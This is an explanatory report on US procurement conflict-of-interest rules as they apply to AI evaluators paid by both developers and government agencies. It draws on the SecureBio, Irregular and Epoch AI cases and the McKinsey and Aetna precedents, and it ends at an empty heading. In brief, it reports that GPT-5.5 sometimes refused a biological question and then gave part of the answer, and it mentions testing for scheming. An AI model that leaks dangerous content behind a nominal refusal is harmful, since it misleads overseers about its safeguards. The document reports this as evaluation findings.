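# Organizational conflict-of-interest rules for AI evaluators that serve both developers and governments

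## Who pays AI evaluators and what counts as an organizational conflict

An organizational conflict of interest (OCI) exists when an organization's other activities or relationships impair its objectivity in government work or give it an unfair advantage in competing for that work. The term comes from procurement law, which covers how governments buy goods and services. In the United States, the OCI rules have long been in Subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal agency purchases.

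Organizational conflict-of-interest rules are much older than AI testing, but they describe a situation that now arises in it. Evaluators are nonprofit or commercial organizations that test AI models or assess safety practices from outside the developer, the company that builds the model. Some evaluators work for developers and also for the government bodies that examine those developers' models. This happens partly because few organizations have the skills to test the most capable models for risks such as their usefulness to someone making a biological weapon, and both developers and governments want to hire them.

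### What evaluators do for each side

Developers use outside evaluators in three ways, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies. An evaluator can check the developer's work by rerunning its tests, by asking whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon, or by reviewing the whole argument from test results to the claim that a model is safe to release. It can test the model with its own methods, which often include red teaming, where testers attack the safeguards as a malicious user would. It can also lend specialists to a developer that lacks them, which makes it closer to extra staff than to an outside judge.

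SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts that specializes in biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio had access to two early versions of the model with the filter on biological content switched off. Its staff ran sets of expert questions and multi-step computer tasks, and three biologists spent about 22 hours talking with the models. On a set of 322 questions about practical virology, the later version outscored every human expert who had taken the test. SecureBio also found that the model sometimes responded with a refusal and then gave part of the answer.

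According to *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), a review of the organization's year, SecureBio does more than test models. It also supplied training data and lists of dangerous biological topics that went into the design of several frontier models (the most capable models of their time). If SecureBio later tests one of those models, it is partly testing its own contribution.

Governments buy a similar mix of services. In the United States, the main customer is a testing center inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and was renamed again in 2026. NIST's overview, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives the current name and lists the center's duties, which include making voluntary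 agreements with developers and evaluators and leading unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The European Commission has its AI Office, which oversees the most capable models under the EU's AI Act.

These bodies can build their own tests, but that is expensive, and much of the expertise is in the private sector. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares this approach with three others: building tests jointly with contractors, funding third parties to build them independently, and leaving the work to developers. Joint development is easier to oversee and can still draw on classified information, but it requires more coordination.

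Evaluators also run tests for governments and advise them. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, leads a three-year project for the AI Office on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026), the team will model how AI could help someone cause such harm, develop tests, red-team models and brief the Commission regularly. Evaluators' advice can also extend to standards. Mueller and Donoughe mention a briefing for CAISI staff who were working on biology-related standards.

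### Kinds of evaluator

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a map of the field, puts model providers, evaluation providers and regulators in separate categories. The evaluation providers are a mixed group with quite different sources of income.

Nonprofit evaluators are funded by donations, fees or both. METR, which studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI systems, accepts no funding from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. Its money comes from donors, including AISI, and in small part from a contract with the AI Office. FAR.AI charges developers, at market rates where practical, but its policy in *We are committed to transparency* caps revenue from for-profit developers at 10 percent of its total. Nonprofit status alone is therefore weak evidence of who funds an evaluator. Evaluators that turn down fees can still depend on developers,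 because companies give access to unreleased models voluntarily, and "you have to stay on their good side," the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

Some companies, including EquiStamp and the cybersecurity specialist Irregular, sell AI evaluations. Apollo Research, whose work includes testing AI models for scheming, announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Before that, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) stated that Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value.

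Research institutes do testing alongside other work. Epoch AI studies trends in AI and builds benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). FutureHouse, a San Francisco laboratory that applies AI to biology, won a £235,084 contract from DSIT (2024) for tests of biological ability in AI systems with access to tools. Rethink Priorities UK, a research organization, beat 17 other bidders to a £5 million contract for research and testing on cyber and autonomous capabilities, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025).

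General audit and consulting firms compete for the same business. In July 2024, the British firm Deloitte LLP won a £400,000 contract for work on chemical and biological benchmarks, which drew four bids (DSIT, *AI Safety Institute*, 2024). *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Booz Allen, a large American defense and technology contractor, also evaluates AI systems for clients.

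### Organizations with clients on both sides

A mention in a system card, the technical document that a developer publishes with a new model, is not enough to show that an evaluator has both developers and governments as clients. For example, Deloitte's American consulting arm has an agreement with NIST, as does the Texas contractor Signature Science (2025). *SecureBio*, a summary of Anthropic's testing of its Claude Mythos Preview model, also credits both firms with helping to develop a set of virology tasks. This is evidence that they cooperated with Anthropic, but it doesn't establish whether Anthropic paid either firm, or on what terms. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, which traces the funding of tests in system cards, found that developers fund some of the outside evaluators they use. For three organizations, public records and the organizations' own statements together provide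 clearer evidence.

Federal contract data show that in August 2025 the US agency NIST made awards to five organizations to test AI models' chemical and biological capabilities: SecureBio, Battelle Memorial Institute, Deloitte Consulting, Signature Science and Frontier Design Group. Each received a basic ordering agreement, which sets terms for later orders without committing the government to place any. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) gives a ceiling of $3 million, which SecureBio was not guaranteed to receive. A task order of 17 October 2025 gave SecureBio about $331,800 it could count on, according to the contract database entry Federal Compass' *Commerce Award*.

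SecureBio also belongs to the consortium that FAR.AI leads for the AI Office. SecureBio (2026) called this work its second major government contract for such tests. The Commission divided €9.08 million among six lots, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding* puts the budget for the consortium's lot at €1.8 million, which covers all its members.

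Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio licensed its tests to several frontier labs in 2025 and carried out evaluation projects with them, but they give no prices. SecureBio asks some for-profit firms to cover the cost of an assessment and refuses any funding that depends on the results. OpenAI covered the costs for GPT-5.5. The first year of SecureBio's agreement with NIST ran from 18 August 2025 to 17 August 2026, so SecureBio did that work for OpenAI while it also had an agreement with the government. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card lists SecureBio and CAISI separately as outside evaluators of the model's biological capabilities, so CAISI and one of its contractors were both examining the same model. This does not mean that SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on the government's behalf.

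Irregular worked for the British government under its earlier name, Pattern Labs. DSIT's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024) records a £195,434 contract dated 9 February 2024 for cyber evaluation, safeguard analysis and advice. DSIT awarded it without competition, saying that, for technical reasons, only Pattern Labs could supply the services. Two months later, the department raised the value by half, to £293,151, and set an end date of 25 April, according to Contracts Finder (2024), the government's contract listing.

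The evidence that Irregular works for developers comes from the company's own publicity. In September 2025 Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million, had millions in annual revenue and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to assess their models. The same day, Irregular's news page carried the press headline *Anthropic And OpenAI Pay This $450 Million Startup To Test AI's Capacity* (2025). Neither item gives the amounts these clients paid. Both appeared well over a year after the British contract ended, so they show that Irregular has had clients on both sides but not that the two jobs overlapped. Irregular later announced that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and government agencies in Europe and the United States had all relied on its work within a single year. That makes overlap likely, but the announcement doesn't name the agencies or date the agreements.

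Epoch AI's *Funders* lists work for OpenAI on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025. It also lists consultations for DSIT in 2024 and 2025 and for the AI Office in 2026. Epoch therefore worked for both developers and governments in each of those years. It describes this work as partnerships and consultations, confirms that it has funding and contractual relationships with both AI companies and government agencies, and aims to charge at least what industry consultants charge. It gives amounts for donations but not for this work, and may leave out engagements under $30,000. The list does not show what Epoch told each government or whether the advice concerned a company that was also a client.

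### What makes a conflict organizational

A personal conflict of interest belongs to an individual, such as an employee who owns shares in a company under test, has a job offer from it or is married to someone who works there. An organizational conflict belongs to the firm or nonprofit as a whole and comes from its contracts, ownership or other lines of business. Replacing one employee can resolve a personal conflict but not an organizational one.

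Apollo's policy covers both personal and organizational conflicts. It removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from the evaluation of that company. To limit conflicts for Apollo itself, it also refuses grants and investments, outside its evaluation contracts, from organizations Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate. Press coverage tends to conflate the two kinds of conflict. Curi reported that a lead outside investigator of a security incident involving OpenAI's models is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which carried out the investigation, said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Any question there concerns one person's family ties and would be the same if METR had no government contracts.

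Procurement lawyers sort organizational conflicts into three kinds:

- Impaired objectivity: a contractor has an interest or incentive that could keep it from giving the government impartial advice. An agency might hire an evaluator to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate while that developer is one of the evaluator's largest customers.
- Unequal access to information: an offeror, meaning an organization that bids for a government contract, holds nonpublic government information that would help it win. An evaluator working inside a government testing center might see the budget and technical plans for next year's tests and then bid to supply them.
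- Biased ground rules: a contractor has helped to shape the requirements or selection criteria of a contract that it may later seek. An evaluator might draft an agency's specification for a biology benchmark and write it, even without meaning to, around a product it already sells.

Each of these risks comes from an organization's position and does not imply that anyone acted wrongly. The FAR's definition covers organizations that are only potentially unable to give impartial advice, so a conflict can exist on the day a contract begins. Thurnherr and fourteen co-authors, including Donoughe of SecureBio, write that an evaluator that needs repeat business from AI companies has a reason to keep them happy with favorable assessments. A particular evaluator may not give in to that incentive. SecureBio's report on the leaky refusals of GPT-5.5 was unwelcome news for a paying client, which counts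 in favor of SecureBio's candor on that occasion. But the financial relationship remained, and an agency that relied on SecureBio's advice about OpenAI would still have to consider it.

### Who handles a conflict in a US purchase

The contracting officer, who awards the contract, must identify and deal with conflicts. Agencies normally invite offers through a solicitation, a document that describes what they want to buy. NIST published its solicitation for the chemical and biological testing work, *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities*, in April 2025, with a deadline of 17 June. It amended the solicitation four times, changing the description of the work among other things, and promised to post bidders' questions and its answers online. Publishing the answers keeps one bidder from learning more than the rest through a private exchange, but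 it doesn't offset what a bidder already knows from earlier government work.

A competitor that thinks the contracting officer misjudged a conflict can file a bid protest, a legal challenge to the award. It can file with the agency itself, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, or the Court of Federal Claims. An evaluator that lost to a rival with developer clients could argue, for instance, that the officer never looked into what those clients were paying for.

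## The US federal rule and the agreements it covers

The contracting officer's duties on conflicts come from Subpart 9.5, which dates from the first edition of the FAR in 1983. Under section 9.504, the officer must identify and evaluate potential conflicts as early in the purchase as possible, and "avoid, neutralize, or mitigate" significant ones before awarding the contract. This means arranging the purchase so that the conflict does not arise, or cancelling out or reducing its effect.

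The word "significant" leaves a lot to the officer's judgment. If an evaluator bidding for NIST work once ran a two-week test for a developer, the officer may decide the test is too minor to matter. The officer must formally document that judgment only if there is a substantive issue. So if a contract file doesn't mention an evaluator's clients, the officer may have considered them and seen no problem, or nobody may have asked.

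Section 9.502 lists types of work in which conflicts are more likely, including consulting and other professional services, help with technical evaluations, and management support. Much of what evaluators do for governments is consulting or technical evaluation, so a contracting officer who buys it has reason to look closely for conflicts.

Subpart 9.5 tells officers to put conflict terms in their solicitations and contracts but gives them no standard wording, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), the notice that proposed replacing the subpart. Some agencies have written their own terms, including the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy, which require contractors to disclose conflicts, and the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, which address mitigation plans. An evaluator that works for two agencies may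 therefore face different terms under the same federal rule.

### Attempts to rewrite the rule

The Defense Department, the General Services Administration (GSA) and NASA issue the FAR jointly. On 26 April 2011, they proposed new conflict-of-interest rules with more detail on bidders that have access to nonpublic information. They withdrew the proposal on 19 March 2021 because so much time had passed and circumstances might have changed.

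Congress acted after a scandal involving the consulting firm McKinsey. McKinsey had advised both the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, and makers of opioid painkillers, including Purdue Pharma. *The Firm and the FDA*, an April 2022 report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, identified at least 22 McKinsey consultants who had worked for both the FDA and opioid companies on related subjects, some at the same time. The report concluded that McKinsey had not disclosed these conflicts to the FDA. McKinsey argued that its FDA work concerned administration and operations, not decisions about particular drugs.

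In December 2024, McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million to resolve federal criminal and civil investigations of its work for Purdue. The civil settlement covered allegations that the firm had failed to tell the FDA about conflicts arising from working for the agency and Purdue at the same time. Because McKinsey settled, no court ruled on those allegations.

By then Congress had passed the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act, which became law on 27 December 2022. The Act directs the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council (FAR Council), the interagency body that oversees the FAR, to define the three kinds of conflict and illustrate them with examples. The council must also supply standard terms that agencies can adapt, and let contracting officers consider professional standards that already bind a contractor. Agencies must then update their own procedures.

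One of the examples the Act requires closely matches the McKinsey case. In it, a regulatory agency hires a consultant whose employees are working at the same time for a company the agency regulates. An evaluator that advises CAISSI while testing models for OpenAI only partly fits this example, because CAISSI does not regulate developers.

The Act is in force, but it directs the people who write the FAR to change the regulation. Evaluators have no new duty under the Act until the regulation changes. Congress set a deadline of 18 months, which ended in June 2024.

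The 2025 proposed rule came out on 15 January, about seven months late, and was open for comment until 17 March. It would empty Subpart 9.5 and move its contents to a new Subpart 3.12. The drafters reasoned that Part 9 deals with whether a contractor is qualified, whereas conflicts have more to do with business ethics, the subject of Part 3. Part 3 already contains the rules on personal conflicts.

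The proposal would also give contracting officers standard wording that they now lack, with two provisions for solicitations and three clauses for contracts. These cover disclosure, mitigation plans and limits on later work. An agency could also accept some risk of impaired objectivity, whereas existing case law requires the officer to find the conflict adequately mitigated. The drafters expected little extra cost because many contractors already face similar terms from individual agencies.

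### What is in force in late 2026

Subpart 9.5 is still in force, and the 2025 proposed rule has not been finalized. On 20 July 2026, two Democratic senators (Peters and Margaret Hassan) and two Republicans (Grassley and Joni Ernst) wrote to Kevin Rhodes, the head of the White House's Office of Federal Procurement Policy. They complained that the June 2024 deadline had passed with the rulemaking incomplete, and asked for a timeline (Peters, Grassley and colleagues, 2026).

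Since the agencies published the proposal, the government has begun to rewrite the entire FAR. The project, called the Revolutionary FAR Overhaul, carries out a 2025 executive order and has two phases. In the first, the FAR Council posted a replacement text, or model deviation, for each part of the FAR. Agencies had 30 days to adopt each one through a class deviation, a standing departure from the ordinary text (National Law Review). The council did not publish the model deviations in the Federal Register. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, describes the deviations as temporary. The second phase is formal rulemaking to make the changes permanent.

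The council's model deviation for Part 9, issued on 21 August 2025, cut and reworded much of the part but kept Subpart 9.5. Comparisons of the old and new texts by the law firm Crowell and in Schwabe's *Part 9* show all the subpart's headings in the new table of contents, from scope (9.500) to examples (9.508), including those on applicability, waiver and the contracting officer's responsibilities. The wording under those headings may have changed, so an evaluator working for an agency that has adopted the deviation should read that agency's text.

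Three weeks later, the council released its model deviation for Part 3, where the 2025 proposed rule would put the conflict rules. According to the law firm Schwabe, the council left the proposal out and said a separate rulemaking would deal with it. The government's regulatory agenda, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 22 September, still listed the conflict rule as a separate case. The overhaul therefore didn't put the proposal into effect.

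Agencies adopted the Part 9 deviation at different times. Defense Department contracting officers had to use it from 17 February 2026, under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* (2026). The government's online list, *FAR Overhaul*, includes 25 agencies under Part 9. The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, is not among them, though it appears under several other parts. The list may be incomplete. According to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), virtually all agencies have adopted the model deviations.

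The uncertainty does not affect the original award of at least one AI testing agreement. SecureBio's agreement with NIST began on 18 August 2025, three days before the council issued the model text for Part 9, so the ordinary Subpart 9.5 applied when NIST chose SecureBio.

The second phase began in June 2026, when the council proposed permanent rules for 17 parts of the FAR. On 18 September it proposed rules for another 16, including Part 9, which is in FAR Case 2026-011. Comments were due by 19 October, and the council gave no date for final rules. Wiley notes that these two rounds accounted for eight of the 12 planned rulemakings. Case 2026-011 cannot change Subpart 9.5 until the council issues a final rule.

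The overhaul was still unfinished on 1 October. Federal News Network's *In ‘unusual arrangement,’ Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (2026) reported that the government had asked Rhodes to stay on in a limited role to help finish it. Nothing published by then had replaced Subpart 9.5.

One pending rulemaking would rewrite Part 9, and a separate one would take the conflict rules out of it. If the council finishes Part 9 first, it will presumably have to amend the part again to carry out the 2022 Act. Evaluators drafting conflict policies for federal work can use the 2025 proposed rule as a guide to how the rules may change, but a contracting officer cannot enforce it as law.

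### Which purchases the rule covers

Subpart 9.5 applies to contracts with both for-profit and nonprofit organizations, including nonprofits that the government created or mainly funds. SecureBio's nonprofit status therefore does not exempt it from the rules that apply to Deloitte Consulting. The 2025 proposed rule would keep this coverage.

On other points, the proposal would cover less than the present rule does. Section 9.502 states that Subpart 9.5 is not limited to any particular kind of acquisition. It has no minimum price and no exception for commercial goods. The main exclusion is for purchases under an agency's own conflict-of-interest statute. The proposal would likewise give way to such statutes, but it would also exempt:

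- contracts and subcontracts at or below the simplified acquisition threshold, the price below which agencies can use simpler buying procedures
- contracts for commercial products
- subcontracts for commercial products or commercial services

These exemptions come from other federal statutes, rather than from a finding that small or commercial purchases are safe. Those statutes generally keep new procurement laws from applying to such purchases unless officials determine that an exemption would be against the government's interest. The FAR Council plans to make that determination for commercial services that an agency buys directly. The Federal Register notice gives two reasons: the 2022 Act specifically mentions consulting, which is a commercial service, and services made up 61 percent of the larger contracts that agencies awarded under commercial procedures in fiscal year 2023.

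The price exemption could matter a great deal for AI testing because many jobs are small. The simplified acquisition threshold was $250,000 when the agencies published the proposal and rose to $350,000 on 1 October 2025. Sixteen days later, NIST gave SecureBio its task order with about $331,800 guaranteed, an amount above the old threshold and below the new one. But the FAR normally counts options and price ceilings toward a threshold, and SecureBio's agreement has a $3 million ceiling. Under the proposed rule, unlike Subpart 9.5, coverage could therefore depend on whether the officer measured the single order or the whole agreement.

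The council may still change this exemption. It asked for comments on whether the rule should cover small contracts that lead to larger ones. For example, an evaluator might take a $60,000 contract to study which biology tests an agency needs, then bid for the contract to build them.

The proposed rule exempts commercial products, which under the FAR include commercial software. The exemption might therefore cover an agency's purchase of a license to an existing test set, like those SecureBio already licenses to developers. Hiring the same evaluator to write new questions or interpret a model's answers would be a service, so the rule would apply if the price was high enough.

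The subcontract exemption is harder to justify for AI evaluation. The council argues that rules for the main contractor give enough protection. But the main contractor on an AI testing job may be a large consulting firm that hires a small specialist to write virology questions and grade the results. The specialist then makes the technical judgments and may also be the one with developers as clients. If its work counted as a commercial service, the proposed standard clauses would not cover it. Subpart 9.5 has no standard clauses for subcontractors either, but it lets the contracting officer write terms for them, whatever the subcontract is worth.

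The 2025 proposed rule would be clearer than the present text about basic ordering agreements like SecureBio's. Under the FAR, such an agreement is not itself a contract, though each order placed under it is. The proposed rule names these agreements and would have officers consider conflicts both when making an agreement and when placing an order. The second check is useful because an evaluator's clients change. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI in April 2026, almost eight months after its NIST agreement began, so a review of its clients at the start could not have included that job.

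### Agreements outside procurement

The FAR governs acquisitions, meaning contracts in which the government uses appropriated funds to buy something for its own use. Subpart 9.5 does not apply when agencies work with outside organizations in other ways. The table shows the main types of agreement an evaluator might have with a US agency.

| Agreement | What each side provides | Does Subpart 9.5 apply? | Conflict terms for the evaluator |
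|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract, or an order under a basic ordering agreement | The agency pays for a service it will use | Yes | Subpart 9.5 and any agency clauses |
| Grant | The agency funds work that serves a public purpose | No | The agency's policy for its awards, with written disclosure |
| Cooperative agreement | As for a grant, but the agency takes a substantial part in the work | No | As for a grant |
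| Cooperative research and development agreement | A federal laboratory shares staff, facilities or data, but pays the partner nothing | No | Whatever the parties negotiate |
| Other transaction | The agency usually pays, on specially negotiated terms | No | Whatever the parties negotiate, plus some procurement ethics law for defense prototypes |
| Unpaid memorandum | The parties exchange access, advice or results | No | Whatever the parties write into it |

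#### Grants and cooperative agreements

The FAR's definition of a contract leaves out grants and cooperative agreements. Federal law requires an agency to choose between a contract and these other forms based on the main purpose of the deal. If CAISI pays an evaluator to tell it whether a particular model could help someone make a weapon, it is buying advice for its own use and needs a procurement contract. If NIST funds a university to improve the science of AI measurement for everyone, it can use a grant. If NIST scientists will help design and run the study, the right form is a cooperative agreement.

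Some projects could fall under the FAR's conflict rules or outside them, depending on what the agency considers their main purpose. A public biology benchmark, for example, would serve researchers generally, but it would also be a tool for the agency that paid for it.

Grants have their own conflict rules, in Part 200 of Title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Section 200.112 requires each funding agency to have a conflict-of-interest policy and requires recipients to disclose potential conflicts in writing under that policy. Whether an evaluator must report its developer clients therefore depends on the agency's policy. Part 200 also uses the term "organizational conflict of interest," but more narrowly, for a recipient that may not be impartial when it buys something from its own parent, affiliate or subsidiary. An evaluator with a grant from NIST and a testing contract from OpenAI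 doesn't have that conflict unless it is related to OpenAI and is buying something from it.

#### Cooperative research agreements

Federal laboratories, including NIST, can make cooperative research and development agreements with outside partners. Both sides may contribute staff, equipment or data. The partner may also contribute money, but the laboratory cannot pay the partner. The statute expressly separates these agreements from procurement contracts.

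NIST used this form for the AI Safety Institute's consortium, whose members included both developers and evaluators. The form suits joint work on testing methods, in which many organizations contribute and no one is selling a service. But the statute's main conflict provision only requires agencies to check that the standards of conduct for their own employees are adequate for this kind of work. It sets no comparable test for an outside partner with commercial interests in the result.

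#### Other transactions

Congress has allowed certain agencies to make agreements called "other transactions," which are not legally procurement contracts, grants, or cooperative agreements. They are meant to let agencies work with companies that the usual procurement rules would deter. The Defense Department uses them for research and prototypes.

If an evaluator built a prototype system for testing military AI under such an agreement, Subpart 9.5 would not apply, though the department could negotiate similar terms. Congress kept the procurement integrity law for prototypes. That law protects the competition for an award by restricting how people obtain and disclose bid and source selection information, but it does not address impaired objectivity.

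#### Unpaid memoranda and private contracts

An agency and another organization can also sign a memorandum that sets out how they will cooperate without either paying the other. In August 2024, for instance, the AI Safety Institute signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. An evaluator could sign a similar memorandum, agreeing to share its test results, comment on draft guidance or meet regularly with government staff. Ethics laws would still bind those staff, but the evaluator's only conflict-of-interest duties would be those in the memorandum.

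The FAR is even less applicable to a contract between a developer and an evaluator. Government officials may rely on the evaluator's report, but if no agency bought the work, no contracting officer had a duty to examine who paid for it.

#### Work done outside a contract can affect a later one

An evaluator that works with the government only through unpaid or grant-funded agreements can stay outside Subpart 9.5. If it bids for a procurement contract, the contracting officer must consider whether its other activities and relationships create a conflict. These can include a grant, a consortium membership or a private client.

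The 2025 proposed rule defines one kind of conflict, biased ground rules, to cover only influence that an organization had "as part of its performance of a Government contract." Suppose an evaluator helps CAISI decide what its next set of cyber tests should measure, and then bids to build them. The definition would cover this conflict if the evaluator gave the advice under a paid contract. Read literally, it would not apply if the evaluator gave the same advice as an unpaid member of a consortium, even though its advantage over other bidders would be the same.

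Competitors also have fewer grounds to challenge agreements outside procurement. GAO generally does not hear protests about grants, cooperative agreements or other transactions, except to decide whether the agency should have used a procurement contract instead. A rival evaluator could argue that the agency chose the wrong kind of agreement, but could not ask GAO to enforce Subpart 9.5 where it does not apply.

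## When work for a developer impairs advice to an agency

Suppose CAISI orders a test of whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The evaluator that gets the order also tests models for the new model's developer, one of its larger customers. The contracting officer has to decide whether the developer's fees create a conflict and, if so, whether it is significant.

The FAR's definition is broad enough to include private clients. It refers to "other activities or relationships with other persons," according to Inside Government Contracts' *A Tale of Two Impaired Objectivity Investigations* (2025). But it doesn't specify how close or valuable a relationship must be. Contracting officers can use the more specific rules in Subpart 9.5 and GAO's bid protest decisions to judge that. The 2025 proposed rule offers more detailed guidance but is not in force.

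### What the present rules cover

Section 9.505-3 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.5* (2026), titled "Providing evaluation services," covers only the evaluation of offers, meaning bids. An agency may not hire a contractor to evaluate the contractor's own offers or a competitor's "without proper safeguards to ensure objectivity." The section would apply to an evaluator that helped NIST score bids for a biology benchmark while bidding for the same work, but not to one testing a finished model, because a model on its own is not an offer. The section also does not mention offers from the contractor's clients.

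Section 9.508 of the subpart also gives nine examples, and the last is the closest to AI testing. In it, an agency that regulates an industry hires a contractor to help build a system for evaluating license applications and to process the applications. The contractor should not consult for any applicant during that work or for a reasonable period afterward. This example would fit well if the United States licensed frontier models and paid evaluators to review the applications, but CAISI issues no licenses.

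Because conflicts may arise in situations that the rules and examples don't cover, section 9.505 directs contracting officers to examine the facts of each contract and use "common sense, good judgment, and sound discretion." One of the section's two underlying principles is to prevent conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgment. An officer who sees a significant potential conflict must send a written analysis and a recommended course of action to the chief of the contracting office before issuing the solicitation.

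The FAR overhaul has barely changed these passages. Schwabe's *Part 9—Contractor Qualifications* (2025) compares the old and new texts and shows that the model deviation keeps 9.505-3 and the examples almost word for word, mainly changing "shall" to "must." The Department of Commerce (2025), NIST's parent, adopted the overhauled Part 3 from 15 January 2026. That part leaves out the 2025 proposed rule. An officer buying tests for CAISI therefore has to work from the general principles in 9.505, with no example that matches the purchase.

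### The Aetna decision

Procurement lawyers distinguish three kinds of conflict, which come from GAO's *Protests of OCHAMPUS Contract Award for Managed Health Care* (1995), usually called *Aetna* after one of the protesters. OCHAMPUS, the office that ran a health program for military families and retirees, wanted a company to manage care in California and Hawaii under a contract it estimated at more than $2.5 billion. A consulting firm, Lewin-VHI, helped write the solicitation and played a large part in judging the bidders' costs.

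One bidder, QualMed, proposed to subcontract the mental health work to Value Behavioral Health for about $183 million. Value Behavioral Health and Lewin-VHI had the same parent company. Lewin-VHI's staff left some of the mental health scoring to a second consulting firm, but they scored other parts, including the sister company's. They also challenged the second firm's scores in meetings that led to changes. Officials considered QualMed and another bidder, Foundation Health, practically tied, and chose QualMed.

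GAO sustained the protests by Aetna and Foundation, although it had no evidence that Lewin-VHI's staff had leaked information or favored the sister company. OCHAMPUS had relied on keeping those staff apart from the subcontractor and giving them no personal financial stake in the result. GAO considered these safeguards irrelevant because the conflict belonged to the organization, not to its employees. It recommended that the agency end QualMed's contract and give the work to Foundation, if otherwise appropriate.

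GAO described impaired objectivity as arising when a firm's government work could involve evaluating itself, because the firm might not seem impartial given its ties to whoever produced the work under review. That description could include an evaluator's ties to a developer that pays it. In *Aetna*, however, the evaluation helped decide whether the evaluator's sister company would get a $183 million subcontract. A developer's fee for testing is usually a weaker tie than common ownership, and a government test does not normally award the developer anything.

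### How an officer would analyze an evaluator's clients

Subpart 9.5 has no checklist for deciding how serious a conflict is. The 2025 proposed rule would add one. Several of its factors resemble those GAO considered in *Aetna*, so a contracting officer can already apply those factors to an AI testing contract.

#### The judgment the work requires

An evaluator has little room to favor a developer when it runs a fixed set of multiple-choice questions and reports the score, though it still chooses how to prompt the model and how many attempts to give it. It has much more room when it decides whether a partly refused answer would really help an attacker, or advises on whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. The proposed rule lists analysis, evaluation and recommendations among the tasks that could require subjective judgment.

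In *Aetna*, GAO concluded that nothing could mitigate the conflict, partly because the cost estimates were largely subjective. They depended on whether Lewin-VHI's staff believed a bidder would succeed in managing care as promised. An evaluator makes a similar prediction when it judges how much a model would help a novice make a weapon.

#### The interests of the evaluator and its affiliates

The officer needs to know about current fees from developers, as well as licenses for test sets, investments and contracts under negotiation. The proposed definition covers "financial or other interests," which could include free access to unreleased models, so an evaluator that charges developers nothing could still have an interest for the officer to consider. METR, for example, takes no funding from AI companies but relies heavily on such access.

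A conflict can also arise through an affiliate, such as a parent company or a subsidiary. In *Aetna*, GAO saw no basis for treating a firm separately from its affiliates when the firm's objectivity is in doubt. Ward & Berry's *Protests Based on Impaired Objectivity Organizational Conflict of Interests* describes a later case in which the Air Force investigated a contractor, Diné Source, but ignored how the contractor's work might benefit its wholly owned subsidiary. GAO found the investigation unreasonable. If one unit of a large consulting firm tested a developer's models while an affiliate helped the developer sell them, an officer who looked only at the testing unit would miss the affiliate's sales work.

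#### How the work could affect those interests

The fees a developer pays an evaluator matter only if the evaluator's government work could affect them, most obviously through repeat business. If the evaluator tells CAISI that a client's model is dangerous, the client may delay the release, lose sales and hire someone else next time.

The evaluator may also be judging its own earlier work. Suppose it tested a model for the developer in April and reported no serious problem, and CAISI hires it to test the same model in June. If it finds a serious danger the second time, it will have to explain why it missed the danger before. It has the same problem if it contributed to the model's design, as SecureBio has done for some developers. These cases fit GAO's idea of a firm evaluating itself more closely than simply taking a developer's fee does. The evaluator would have an incentive to defend its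 earlier work even if the developer never hired it again.

A conflict can also arise when the evaluator tests a model made by a competitor of one of its clients. An unfavorable finding might help the client, so an officer should ask about every developer client, including those whose models are not being tested.

#### How severe the effect would be

The proposed rule would have officers consider whether a conflict is likely to come up once or twice or throughout the contract, and how much it could harm the agency's mission. An evaluator has a limited conflict if it tests ten companies' models and one of those companies is a small client. If the contract covers a single model whose developer supplies a third of the evaluator's income, the conflict affects everything the agency is paying for.

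Neither the present rule nor the proposal sets a threshold in dollars or as a share of revenue, but *Aetna* gives a rough sense of scale. The same purchase had raised an earlier conflict in 1992, when another company with the same parent as Lewin-VHI was going to supply software to Foundation for less than $3 million over about five years. GAO called that role *de minimis*, or too small to matter, in contrast to a subcontract more than 50 times larger.

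Those sums related to a $2.5 billion health contract, so they can't simply be applied to a nonprofit with 30 employees, for which $300,000 may be a large part of annual income. FAR.AI limits developer revenue to 10 percent of its total revenue. That limit is useful information for an officer, but it's FAR.AI's own policy, not a legal safe harbor. A client that provides little revenue can still matter if the evaluator depends on it for access to models.

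#### How much the agency can check

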